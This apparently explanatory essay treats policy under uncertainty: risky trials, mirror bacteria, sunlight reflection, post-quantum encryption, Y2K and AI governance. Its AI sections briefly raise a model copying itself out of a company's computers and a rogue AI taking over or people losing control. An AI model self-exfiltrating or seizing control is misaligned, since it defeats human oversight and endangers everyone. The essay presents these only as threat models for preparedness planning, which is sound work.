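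A trial that harms nobody can still teach people how to do harm, and sometimes a hint is enough. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, spoke of a bomb-making method so simple that he did not want to describe it. The remark appeared in a book and prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. They would still have needed uranium or plutonium, which governments control fairly well.

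A trial may also be unwise because it can make a full release harder to refuse. By the end of a field trial, the company has staff, a factory and farmers waiting for the product, and officials who would once have refused may no longer feel able to. The staging formula assumes that they refuse whenever the trial reveals harm. If they would refuse only half the time, q is effectively halved. In the earlier example, staging is then the best option when the probability of harm is between about 4% and 11%, rather than between about 2% and 15%.

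In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom illustrates the general problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits mostly luck for the fact that nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Once people have drawn a ball, they cannot put it back. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could have discovered this with a very small experiment, and caution afterwards would not have helped much.

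Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they become much better at preventive policing and global governance. He leaves open whether this is true. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour, but inventors sometimes have a fair idea of how dangerous a technology will be before they develop it, so a regulator does not have to settle whether the hypothesis is true to decide whether an experiment should be run.

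### Questions to ask before a trial

1. Could the harm reproduce or spread by itself? If it could, the size of the trial says little about the size of the harm.

2. Could anyone recall it? The question applies to knowledge as well as to organisms, since nobody can withdraw a method from the scientific literature once others have read it.

3. Is there a safer way to answer the question? Physicists used calculations to work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tests on parts of an organism may do instead of tests on the whole.

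4. Who else will be able to repeat the work? Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of letting a dangerous organism escape. Over 20 years the chance is about 2%. If 50 laboratories copy the work, it is about 63%, and that leaves out anyone who releases the organism on purpose.

5. Would the people in charge really stop? A stopping rule is not enough if the people who apply it want the work to go on, so someone with no stake in it should have the power to end it.

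A trial may still be acceptable if one answer is worrying. The nitrogen bacterium can reproduce, but other microbes would compete with it and eat it, and a treatment that kills it could be ready before the first field trial. Officials should refuse outright when the harm could spread, nobody could reverse it, and the worst outcome with a known mechanism would be intolerable. In most other cases, they can attach conditions.

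### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

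The danger arises because biological molecules need the right shapes to fit together. When ordinary bacteria enter the body, immune cells cut up their proteins and display the pieces, which helps trigger antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Bacteria get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and a healthy animal normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply inside it until it died. Plants and insects seem to have similar weaknesses.

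Mirror bacteria would also have fewer natural enemies outdoors. Phages, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Much of the available food would have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues set out this argument in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024. The 38 scientists included some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had begun as sceptics. They gave no probability, but wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

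They also explained why containment would not be enough. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, as Roy Curtiss did with his weakened *E. coli* after Asilomar. But bacteria evolve, people make mistakes, and even high-security laboratories have accidents. Once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone else could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

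In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, imagines how mirror life might be built anyway. A future drug company could promise to do it safely and ask the public to trust its containment.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and they wanted funders to publicly refuse to pay for it. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and they suggested monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. These measures are meant to leave several difficult, slow and expensive steps between any laboratory and a living mirror cell.

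They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most work on building ordinary cells from scratch could also continue. They encouraged research on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and on ways to detect mirror bacteria, as long as the work doesn't involve making the bacteria or their key precursors.

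### What scientific bodies and critics have said

Scientific bodies have mostly accepted the main recommendation. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium, and that participants at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that the risks are not severe. The World Health Organization sees few benefits in mirror life beyond scientific curiosity, and its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that better chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, asks governments to agree on red lines well before anyone can cross them, because progress on the components will make mirror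 life cheaper to create and let more people attempt it.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider ban on experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. It does not yet stop privately funded work, and it does not restrict most purely computational research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy officer calls prohibition a risk in itself and asks for investment in safer laboratories. This objection is serious where the research might lead to vaccines, but it is weak against the ban on mirror organisms, which few people expect to be useful.

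Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, gives more detailed reasons in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses. Several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, he says, and chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant germs to be far more dangerous than mirror bacteria.

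Perrin may be right about the immune system, where the evidence is thin on both sides. He is less convincing on antibiotics, since they would not protect wild plants and animals even if they cured people. Even someone who thought Perrin 99% likely to be right would have little reason to make a mirror bacterium, because that leaves a 1% chance of harm to much of the living world, and the main benefit is a cheaper way to produce molecules that chemists can probably make by other means.

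Researchers can test Perrin's claims without making a mirror bacterium. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and on which antibiotics would still work against mirror bacteria. If the results support Perrin, the prohibition can be loosened, which is much easier than removing an organism that has escaped.

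The harder dispute is about how early to stop. Every cell needs ribosomes, the large molecular machines that assemble proteins, so a mirror ribosome would be a big step towards a mirror cell, but it could also make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Speakers at an American workshop in September 2025, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), disagreed about whether mirror cells would survive outdoors, and several wanted more evidence before anyone chose measures. Ellington had doubts about the danger but still suggested that the ribosome might be a red line.

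Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38 authors and a founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit on research should not be set just short of disaster, because even a slight breach would then put the world at risk. This favours stopping at the ribosome, provided that WHO is right about chemical methods. If those methods prove too slow or expensive for useful drugs, an early limit will have greater drawbacks and regulators should reconsider it.

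### Reflecting sunlight

Outdoor research on cooling the planet raises a different problem, because harmless experiments could lead to harmful attempts to cool it. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by spreading fine particles that reflect sunlight through the stratosphere. Some scientists want to know whether people could do the same with aircraft.

A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release between 100 grams and two kilograms of a mineral powder such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and measure how the particles behaved. By common estimates, cooling the planet by 1°C would take about ten million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, five billion times the most that SCoPEx would have released at once. The powder could not reproduce and would eventually have drifted to the ground.

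SCoPEx never released any particles. The team planned to begin in June 2021 by testing the balloon's equipment over northern Sweden, without particles on board. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology itself was too dangerous to pursue. In March 2021 the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had held discussions in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard announced the end of the project three years later.

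The critics feared that research leads to deployment, and there is a good scientific reason for that fear. The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues argued in 2010 that nobody can fully test this kind of cooling without doing it. Its effects on rainfall would be impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather unless the releases were very large and went on for years. In the staging formula, q is close to zero for the harms that matter most, such as a failed monsoon. A small experiment can answer questions about particles but not about those harms, so anyone who wants to know about them has an argument for a bigger experiment.

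Some reasons against experiments are political. A research programme creates careers, patents and companies that benefit if the work grows. Governments may cut emissions less if they expect a cheap way to cool the planet later. A large deployment would also be hard to end, because the warming it had offset would return within a decade or two if it stopped suddenly. In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international agreement that would rule out using the technology, testing it outdoors and funding it publicly.

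The record so far gives the fear only limited support. Protesters stopped SCoPEx before it released any material, and in 2012 a British team abandoned a plan to spray water from a balloon, partly because of a dispute about patents. Small experiments like these have been easy to stop, but both ended before they had produced results or much of an industry, so they don't show that a successful programme would be as easy to stop.

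Britain has since decided to pay for outdoor work. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative projects, announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. Most of them are modelling, laboratory work, monitoring or studies of ethics and governance. A few include outdoor trials, such as pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it and spraying fine sea salt to brighten clouds. In the one stratospheric project, a balloon would carry up small samples of mineral dust and bring them back without releasing them. ARIA said it would fund no deployment and that trials must be small, limited in time and reversible. It also required researchers to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before starting.

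These conditions deal well with physical harm and with the complaint from Sweden about consultation. They do less about the pressure to expand, since the programme can grow even if each trial is small and reversible. ARIA could reduce that pressure by capping the total quantity used across all its trials, stating which findings would end the programme, and leaving any decision about larger trials to a body that does not fund the research. With limits like these, the case for refusing such small experiments is weak.

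### When refusing to look is the greater danger

People who defend risky research often argue that a danger remains even if nobody studies it. This argument is strong for sunlight reflection, because a government facing deadly heat might deploy the technology whether or not anyone had researched it, and the deployment would do more damage if nobody knew how the particles affected the ozone layer. Private groups may not wait for research either. In 2022 an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without a research programme behind them.

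The history of mirror life also supports the reply, up to a point. Scientists warned about mirror organisms in 1992, but nobody followed up with a thorough study, and as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. That year, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, to work on biosecurity. Someone there had suggested looking into mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Esvelt began by reading, and later became one of the 38 authors, who reached their conclusions from existing immunology and ecology without making anything dangerous.

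So a ministry can pay for research that looks for a danger while forbidding anyone to build it, though the two activities are not always separate. Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends, since someone who learns how to make a virus evade the immune system for gene therapy has also learned something about making a worse disease. He cut a section on particular viruses from the published version of his talk, though the information was already public, because he saw no good reason to collect such details in one place. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard and another of the 38, has said of mirror life that a mischievous person could already "start with what we've already published and run with it".

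If a study would reveal how to cause harm, officials should ask who needs the answer and whether a few people could find it without publishing the method. They should usually fund studies that would not reveal this, particularly if they have just refused an experiment. When they refuse an experiment, they should state what evidence would change their decision and provide some money to look for it, so that the ministry is better informed when the next applicant asks.

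## Preparing for harms that are plausible but unquantified

Refusing one experiment doesn't remove the danger, because another country may run it. A trial that does go ahead may miss harm that develops slowly. The environment ministry therefore has to be ready for damage it cannot predict. It could pay for a treatment that kills the nitrogen bacterium, which would help only against that threat. Or it could build a soil laboratory to monitor farmland for any unusual change, whether caused by the bacterium, a new pesticide or a plant disease from abroad.

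### Named threats and general capacity

Preparing for a specific threat usually protects better against it, but general capacity also gives some protection against threats that nobody has named. Suppose the treatment costs 4 million euros and would save 200 million if the strain damaged the soil. On expected costs, it is worth buying if the chance of that damage is above 2%. The laboratory costs 6 million and would save 100 million in each of five different emergencies, so it is worth buying if their chances add up to more than 6%, an average of 1.2% each. Officials who cannot estimate any of these chances can still see that the case for the laboratory depends less on any one of them. But if the bacterium is their only serious worry, the laboratory is worth buying only if the chance of damage is above 6%, compared with 2% for the treatment.

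The number of harms a preparation would help with is one thing to compare. Officials should also ask how long it takes to build, what they lose if the threat never comes, and whether the preparation adds a danger of its own. With some invented figures:

| Preparation | Helps against | Time to build | Loss if nothing happens | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil samples | Any change in the soil | Weeks, but only before release | €0.2 million | None |
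| Soil laboratory | Most soil emergencies | 3 years | €6 million, less the value of its everyday work | Little |
| Treatment for the strain | This strain only | 4 years | €4 million | May kill useful bacteria |
| Fertiliser reserve | Failed bacterium, interrupted imports | 2 months | Storage costs | Fire and explosion |

How long a preparation takes often matters more than how frightening the threat is. The ministry can wait for signs of trouble before buying fertiliser, because fertiliser that arrives two months later will probably still be in time, but it cannot delay the laboratory in the same way, since recruiting and training good soil scientists takes years.

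It is easy to forget that preparations can themselves cause harm. In August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, exploded in a warehouse in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. It was not being stored as a precaution, but a badly run reserve would carry the same danger. A stored treatment can also do harm without being used, if having it makes officials willing to approve a release they would otherwise have refused.

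### When to start, without a probability

Cryptographers have a simple way to decide when to begin a slow preparation. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers are thought to be unable to solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, but nobody knows when anyone will build one. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations have to change their encryption before such a computer exists, and sooner still if their data must stay secret for a long time.

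Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, puts this as an inequality. X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years needed to switch to new encryption, and Z is the number of years until someone can break the old kind. An organisation is already late if:

X + Y > Z

Suppose a hospital's data must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 8, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 15. Since 10 + 8 = 18, the hospital is already three years late. If it starts today, it will finish in year 8. A file it encrypts the old way in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who has kept a copy can read it in year 15. Attackers could also read anything else the hospital sends between year 5 and year 8 before its 10 years are up. To prevent this, the hospital would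 have to finish by year 5, three years sooner than it can.

Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

Data with different lifetimes can have very different deadlines, even in one building. With Y at 8 and Z at 15:

| Data | Years it must stay secret | X + Y | Result |
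|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | 0 | 8 | 7 years to spare |
| Five-year business plan | 5 | 13 | 2 years to spare |
| Ten-year contract | 10 | 18 | 3 years late |
| Medical record | 50 | 58 | 43 years late |

A manager can use Mosca's inequality without relying on his estimates of the odds that someone will break a common encryption standard by certain dates. The hospital knows from its own rules how long its records must stay secret (X), and its engineers can estimate how long it will take to replace the encryption (Y). It then only has to ask whether anyone will vouch for the old encryption for the next 18 years, the sum of X and Y. If nobody will, the hospital should start replacing it.

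This argument is weaker than it looks, because anyone who assumes that Z is two years can conclude that almost any organisation is late in preparing for almost anything. The inequality shows when to start a worthwhile preparation, but whether the preparation is worthwhile still depends on its cost and on what else it would protect. Being late also doesn't mean that an organisation should simply hurry. Mosca warns that a rushed switch is expensive and disruptive and leaves new weaknesses behind. The hospital can often do better by reducing X, for instance by deleting records it has no duty to keep, or by listing every system that uses encryption, which shortens Y later.

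When the ministry needs to start work on the treatment depends only on how long the treatment takes to develop and how soon the company could be selling the bacterium everywhere. If development takes four years and the company could be selling it everywhere in three, the ministry needed to start a year ago.

### Replacing the internet's encryption

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for methods that would resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Researchers submitted dozens of designs and spent years trying to break each other's. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a promising candidate, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. Most organisations therefore had no final standard to switch to for eight years, and anyone estimating Y in 2016 should have included that delay.

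The switch to post-quantum cryptography became urgent when AI companies reported discoveries that affected encryption now in use, which few people had planned for. On 2 December 2026 the NSA responded by telling the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their switch immediately. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed a faster move the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

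Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found long-standing weaknesses in the mathematics behind some older encryption. The weaknesses do not affect the new NIST standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods, but Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families, is affected.

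An organisation that had already switched out of fear of quantum computers was also protected against an attack it had never heard of, because both threats were aimed at the same old mathematics and the switch got rid of it. A cheaper plan would have been to watch the quantum laboratories and start switching when one of them got close. That plan would have been reasonable against quantum computers if switching were quick, but it would have given no warning in December 2026. When two preparations cost about the same, removing a weakness is usually better than guarding against one way of exploiting it.

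This was partly luck, since the AI models could have found the flaw in the new mathematics instead. The good result was also incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years later and have now moved it up to the first half of 2027, so even the two companies that found the problem were not ready for it. Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded.

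### Doubts about the replacement

Two of NIST's three standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but seems extremely hard in so many dimensions. To keep keys short, these standards use lattices with extra structure, and cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit it.

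On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by one of its internal models. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning that the work grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers want. In their joint statement two days later, the US government and the eight companies still urged organisations to move to NIST's standards, although researchers expect attacks to improve, as Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

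That advice makes sense because the older encryption has a known quantum attack and now a second, undisclosed problem, while the new attack on lattices works only on certain problems and would also need a quantum computer. But a hospital that spends eight years switching to lattices, and would need another eight to change again, is prepared only for a future in which lattices stay secure.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers had already used an AI model that summer to weaken HAWK, a less prominent digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. No working system relied on it. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone can check such an attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a reduced version of HAWK. In a passage quoted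 by Willison (2026), Green says there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since people are still choosing the replacements, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at once.

Crypto-agility, the ability to swap one encryption method for another without rebuilding the system around it, would help here. Otto treats agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. Agility shortens the migration time, Mosca's Y, for every future switch, including those nobody has a reason to make yet. NIST has taken a similar precaution by standardising a signature method that doesn't use lattices, which provides an alternative if lattice-based methods fail.

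### The Year 2000 problem

A second threat in December 2026 showed that the preparation had been useful. Usually no second threat follows, and people argue for years about whether successful preparation was necessary.

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a program might treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent the late 1990s finding and repairing such programs. Common estimates put the worldwide cost between $300 billion and $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain, and they had no obvious disasters either.

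Critics took this to mean that most of the money had been wasted. It may have been, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the calm in January fits several explanations. Countries that relied less on old, custom-made software had less to repair. Software firms that fixed their products for American customers sold the fixed versions abroad too, so a country could benefit from repairs it had not paid for. Late starters could copy methods others had worked out. If these explanations are right, the low spenders were safe partly because others had spent so much. But most faults may also have been easy to fix once they appeared, in which case waiting for minor systems to fail would have been cheaper.

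A tally of power cuts and grounded planes on New Year's Day would miss errors discovered later. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and staff did not find the fault until May. By then, 154 women had received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The best evidence about the repairs comes from tests before the date, when engineers set a system's clock forward to see what it did. If a payment system failed the test, the bank had a good reason to repair it. There is therefore a strong case for spending heavily on banks, hospitals and power stations, but a much weaker one for checking every office machine. The ministry could test its own preparations too, by having someone add a harmless marked microbe to a few fields without telling the laboratory which ones, and seeing how long the staff take to find it. If they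 never do, the ministry will have learned before an emergency that its 6 million euros bought very little.

People preparing for the Year 2000 computer problem knew the day it would arrive. Harms from most new technologies have no known date, and it is harder to keep funding a laboratory when nobody can say what year it will be needed.

### Who gets the credit

Elected governments have another reason to prepare too little. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief after disasters. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood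 protection and training for firefighters, had no detectable effect on the party's vote share.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that the average dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. In the cycle that ended in 2000, the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. Spending one more dollar per person on preparedness would have cost about $291 million and left the public some $4 billion better off, if each extra dollar had done as much good as the average one. They acknowledge that the extra dollars would probably have done less, because governments tend to pay for the most pressing projects first.

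The ministry shouldn't apply the $15 figure to its soil laboratory. Researchers can compare flood and storm damage before and after the spending because these disasters happen often enough, but they can't do that for a harm that has never happened.

The reason voters behave like this is less clear. One explanation is that they never see the flood that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra could not test that directly, but they found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Clearing debris for a whole town won no votes, so part of the reason may be that voters don't reward public goods in general.

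Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about preventing disasters. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and preferred candidates who offered it. Ballot measures to pay for prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear less about prevention because it happens quietly, while relief follows a newsworthy disaster. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

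The two findings are compatible because survey respondents are told about the preparation before they are asked what they think of it, and voters in an election aren't. If Gilens and colleagues are right, a minister can get some credit for the laboratory by making it visible, for example by publishing the results of the marked-microbe test. Healy and Malhotra found no extra reward for larger projects, which ought to be easier to notice, but they had no data on news coverage. Until somebody tests whether visibility helps, a minister who pays for preparation should expect little credit from voters.

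### Keeping options open on AI

The most developed proposal for general preparation in AI policy is *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well, in case that becomes necessary.

The published essay rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
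2. People are profoundly uncertain about what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, and how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

A preview of Winter and Bullock's essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument is better without it, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a well-informed government. The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, which is Mosca's point about Y. If governments could hire experts and write good rules in a month, there would be little reason to begin early.

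Many of the proposed measures would give governments more information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive findings privately to a government office. Independent auditors would later check that the companies follow those policies. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when their employer has broken no law. Governments would test the most advanced models themselves and share what they learn with allies.

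Governments would also pay more for technical staff, and might keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. They would write security standards to help companies protect their models from theft. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal rule to replace them. Regulators, rather than legislators, would define which models count as advanced, so that the definition could change quickly. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had produced a leading model whose final base training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

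The strategy is "radical" because they would let governments spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify a measure's cost many times over. This argument is open to Munthe's black hole challenge, since the same reasoning would support any number of other measures with a 5% chance of helping. Most of the individual proposals are cheap enough to justify without it. Governments would do better to set a generous budget with a review date, as Munthe suggests for existential risks in general.

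### What it would cost companies

Winter and Bullock say that these measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. This is convincing for reporting. They point to a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government abandoned after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

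The claim is weaker for the later items on the list. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are a little more burdensome than reports, that publishing sensitive information can give away trade secrets, and that whistleblower laws may bring some frivolous lawsuits. Security is probably the largest expense. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service would be a major undertaking for any company, and Winter and Bullock avoid imposing that cost by making the standards voluntary. Companies could then ignore the standards. Winter and Bullock suggest that the government could make them a condition of its contracts, but this would place a real burden on the companies that wanted those contracts.

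*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. The leading AI companies have published policies on what they will test for and when they will hold a model back. Mengesha argues that these policies are nearly all about prevention. They include little about how companies, cloud providers, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would work together if prevention failed. For instance, if a model copied itself out of a company's computers and then failed to improve itself further, it isn't clear who would have to tell whom, or who would act first.

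Mengesha thinks the gap persists because everyone benefits a little when society can absorb a shock, but the costs fall on the companies that have to slow down, limit what they release, or keep staff and equipment on standby. Companies also like to stay vague about what they would do, since a published commitment limits their options in dealing with rivals and regulators. So the claim of negligible cost holds for most of the measures that only gather information, but not for keeping the means to respond. A government that could only gather information would learn about an emergency quickly but could do little about it.

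His remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would describe a set of possible emergencies, and each company or agency would file a plan saying what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts and run drills. Companies with better plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies might also have to put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

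Other fields already have versions of some of these parts. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for describing accidents. Nobody has tried the full registry for AI, though, and Mengesha warns that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or that everyone might relax because the plans existed. Drills would catch some of these problems, provided the authority chose the scenario and gave no notice.

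The events of December 2026 are somewhat encouraging. Two rival AI companies had each told the government about a dangerous discovery and consulted it about what to reveal, and eight large companies then endorsed the same response within a day. But the eight companies were endorsing existing standards, and there is no agreed response to an escaped model.

Preparation of this kind may also add a danger, because a government with more power over AI might use it too early or badly. Winter and Bullock describe this worry as giving regulators a hammer and having them "hallucinate nails". They rely mainly on legislators to keep regulators in check. Bullock (2026) adds that companies might themselves prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action. Winter and Bullock also chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could turn those against lawful companies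 or political opponents. That choice is the best part of their answer, since an office that is good at testing models is much harder to abuse than emergency powers are.

### If the harm is extinction

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, thinks most of this preparation misses the point. Asked in January 2026 how societies could become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026) replied that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in every area in about five years unless people change course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He sees an international ban on developing more powerful systems as the main priority, and thinks other measures may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

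He is right about recovery, because back-up power stations, emergency funds and food reserves are worthless when nobody is left to use them. They would help in many smaller disasters, but that does not make them useful against extinction. A government that took extinction seriously would still be unprepared for it if it spent its whole budget on recovery.

Preparation also includes noticing a harm and stopping it before it is complete, and whether the objection holds there depends on how fast the harm unfolds. Krueger describes two routes to extinction: a rogue AI takes over quickly, or people gradually lose control as AI systems take over what they do. A well-informed government would have time to respond to a gradual loss of control but might not have time to respond to a fast one. If the loss took less time than the response, even excellent reporting would not enable officials to stop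 it. Mosca's inequality applies to the preparation as well. If Krueger's figure of five years is right, an institution or treaty that takes eight years to establish will come too late.

Whether governments should halt AI development is a separate question, which depends on a halt's other effects as well as the harms it might prevent. But even enforcing a ban would require much of what Winter and Bullock propose. Inspectors would have to know which companies were training large models, employees would need a safe way to report a secret project, and officials would have to be able to tell forbidden systems from permitted ones. Someone who agrees with Krueger therefore has good reason to want those measures quickly.

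## Testing a drastic measure before adopting it

Officials who fear their preparations will come too late tend to want more drastic measures. Suppose that in the second season of the field trial, a laboratory finds the engineered genes in wild bacteria three kilometres outside the plot. Nobody has seen any damage. The minister wants to spray the whole valley with the treatment that kills the strain, and the officials have a week to advise on it.

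They don't know what the genes would do to the soil, so they don't know how much damage spraying would prevent. They also don't know whether a treatment designed for one strain would work on other bacteria that have picked up its genes, or how wheat would grow once the spray had killed the useful bacteria around it. On expected costs, spraying is worthwhile only if:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the chance of harm, L is the loss if the harm happens, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the total of the measure's downsides, including its expense and any damage it does. All four are uncertain. People who argue for a drastic measure usually point out that nobody can rule out a large p or L, but someone who can't predict what a few stray genes will do to a field can't be confident about how much a valley-wide spray will protect or damage it either.

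The officials can still ask five questions about the measure itself:

1. What new harms could it cause? The spray might leave the soil in worse condition than the genes would.

2. Can anyone undo it? The minister can lift a planting ban next spring, but nobody can quickly restore the soil life of a whole valley.

3. How will other people react? Farmers who expect the ministry to spray their land may stop sending in samples.

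4. Would a smaller measure do most of the work? The ministry could end the trial, treat the plot and a strip around it, and test the wider valley every month.

5. Who has agreed to it? The farmers would bear most of the damage, and so might a province downstream that nobody has asked.

A drastic measure can pass this test. The proposed prohibition on mirror bacteria does well on all five questions, because it creates few new dangers, governments could lift it later, and many of the scientists it restricts support it. The spray does badly on nearly all of them, so the officials should recommend the smaller measure.

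### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

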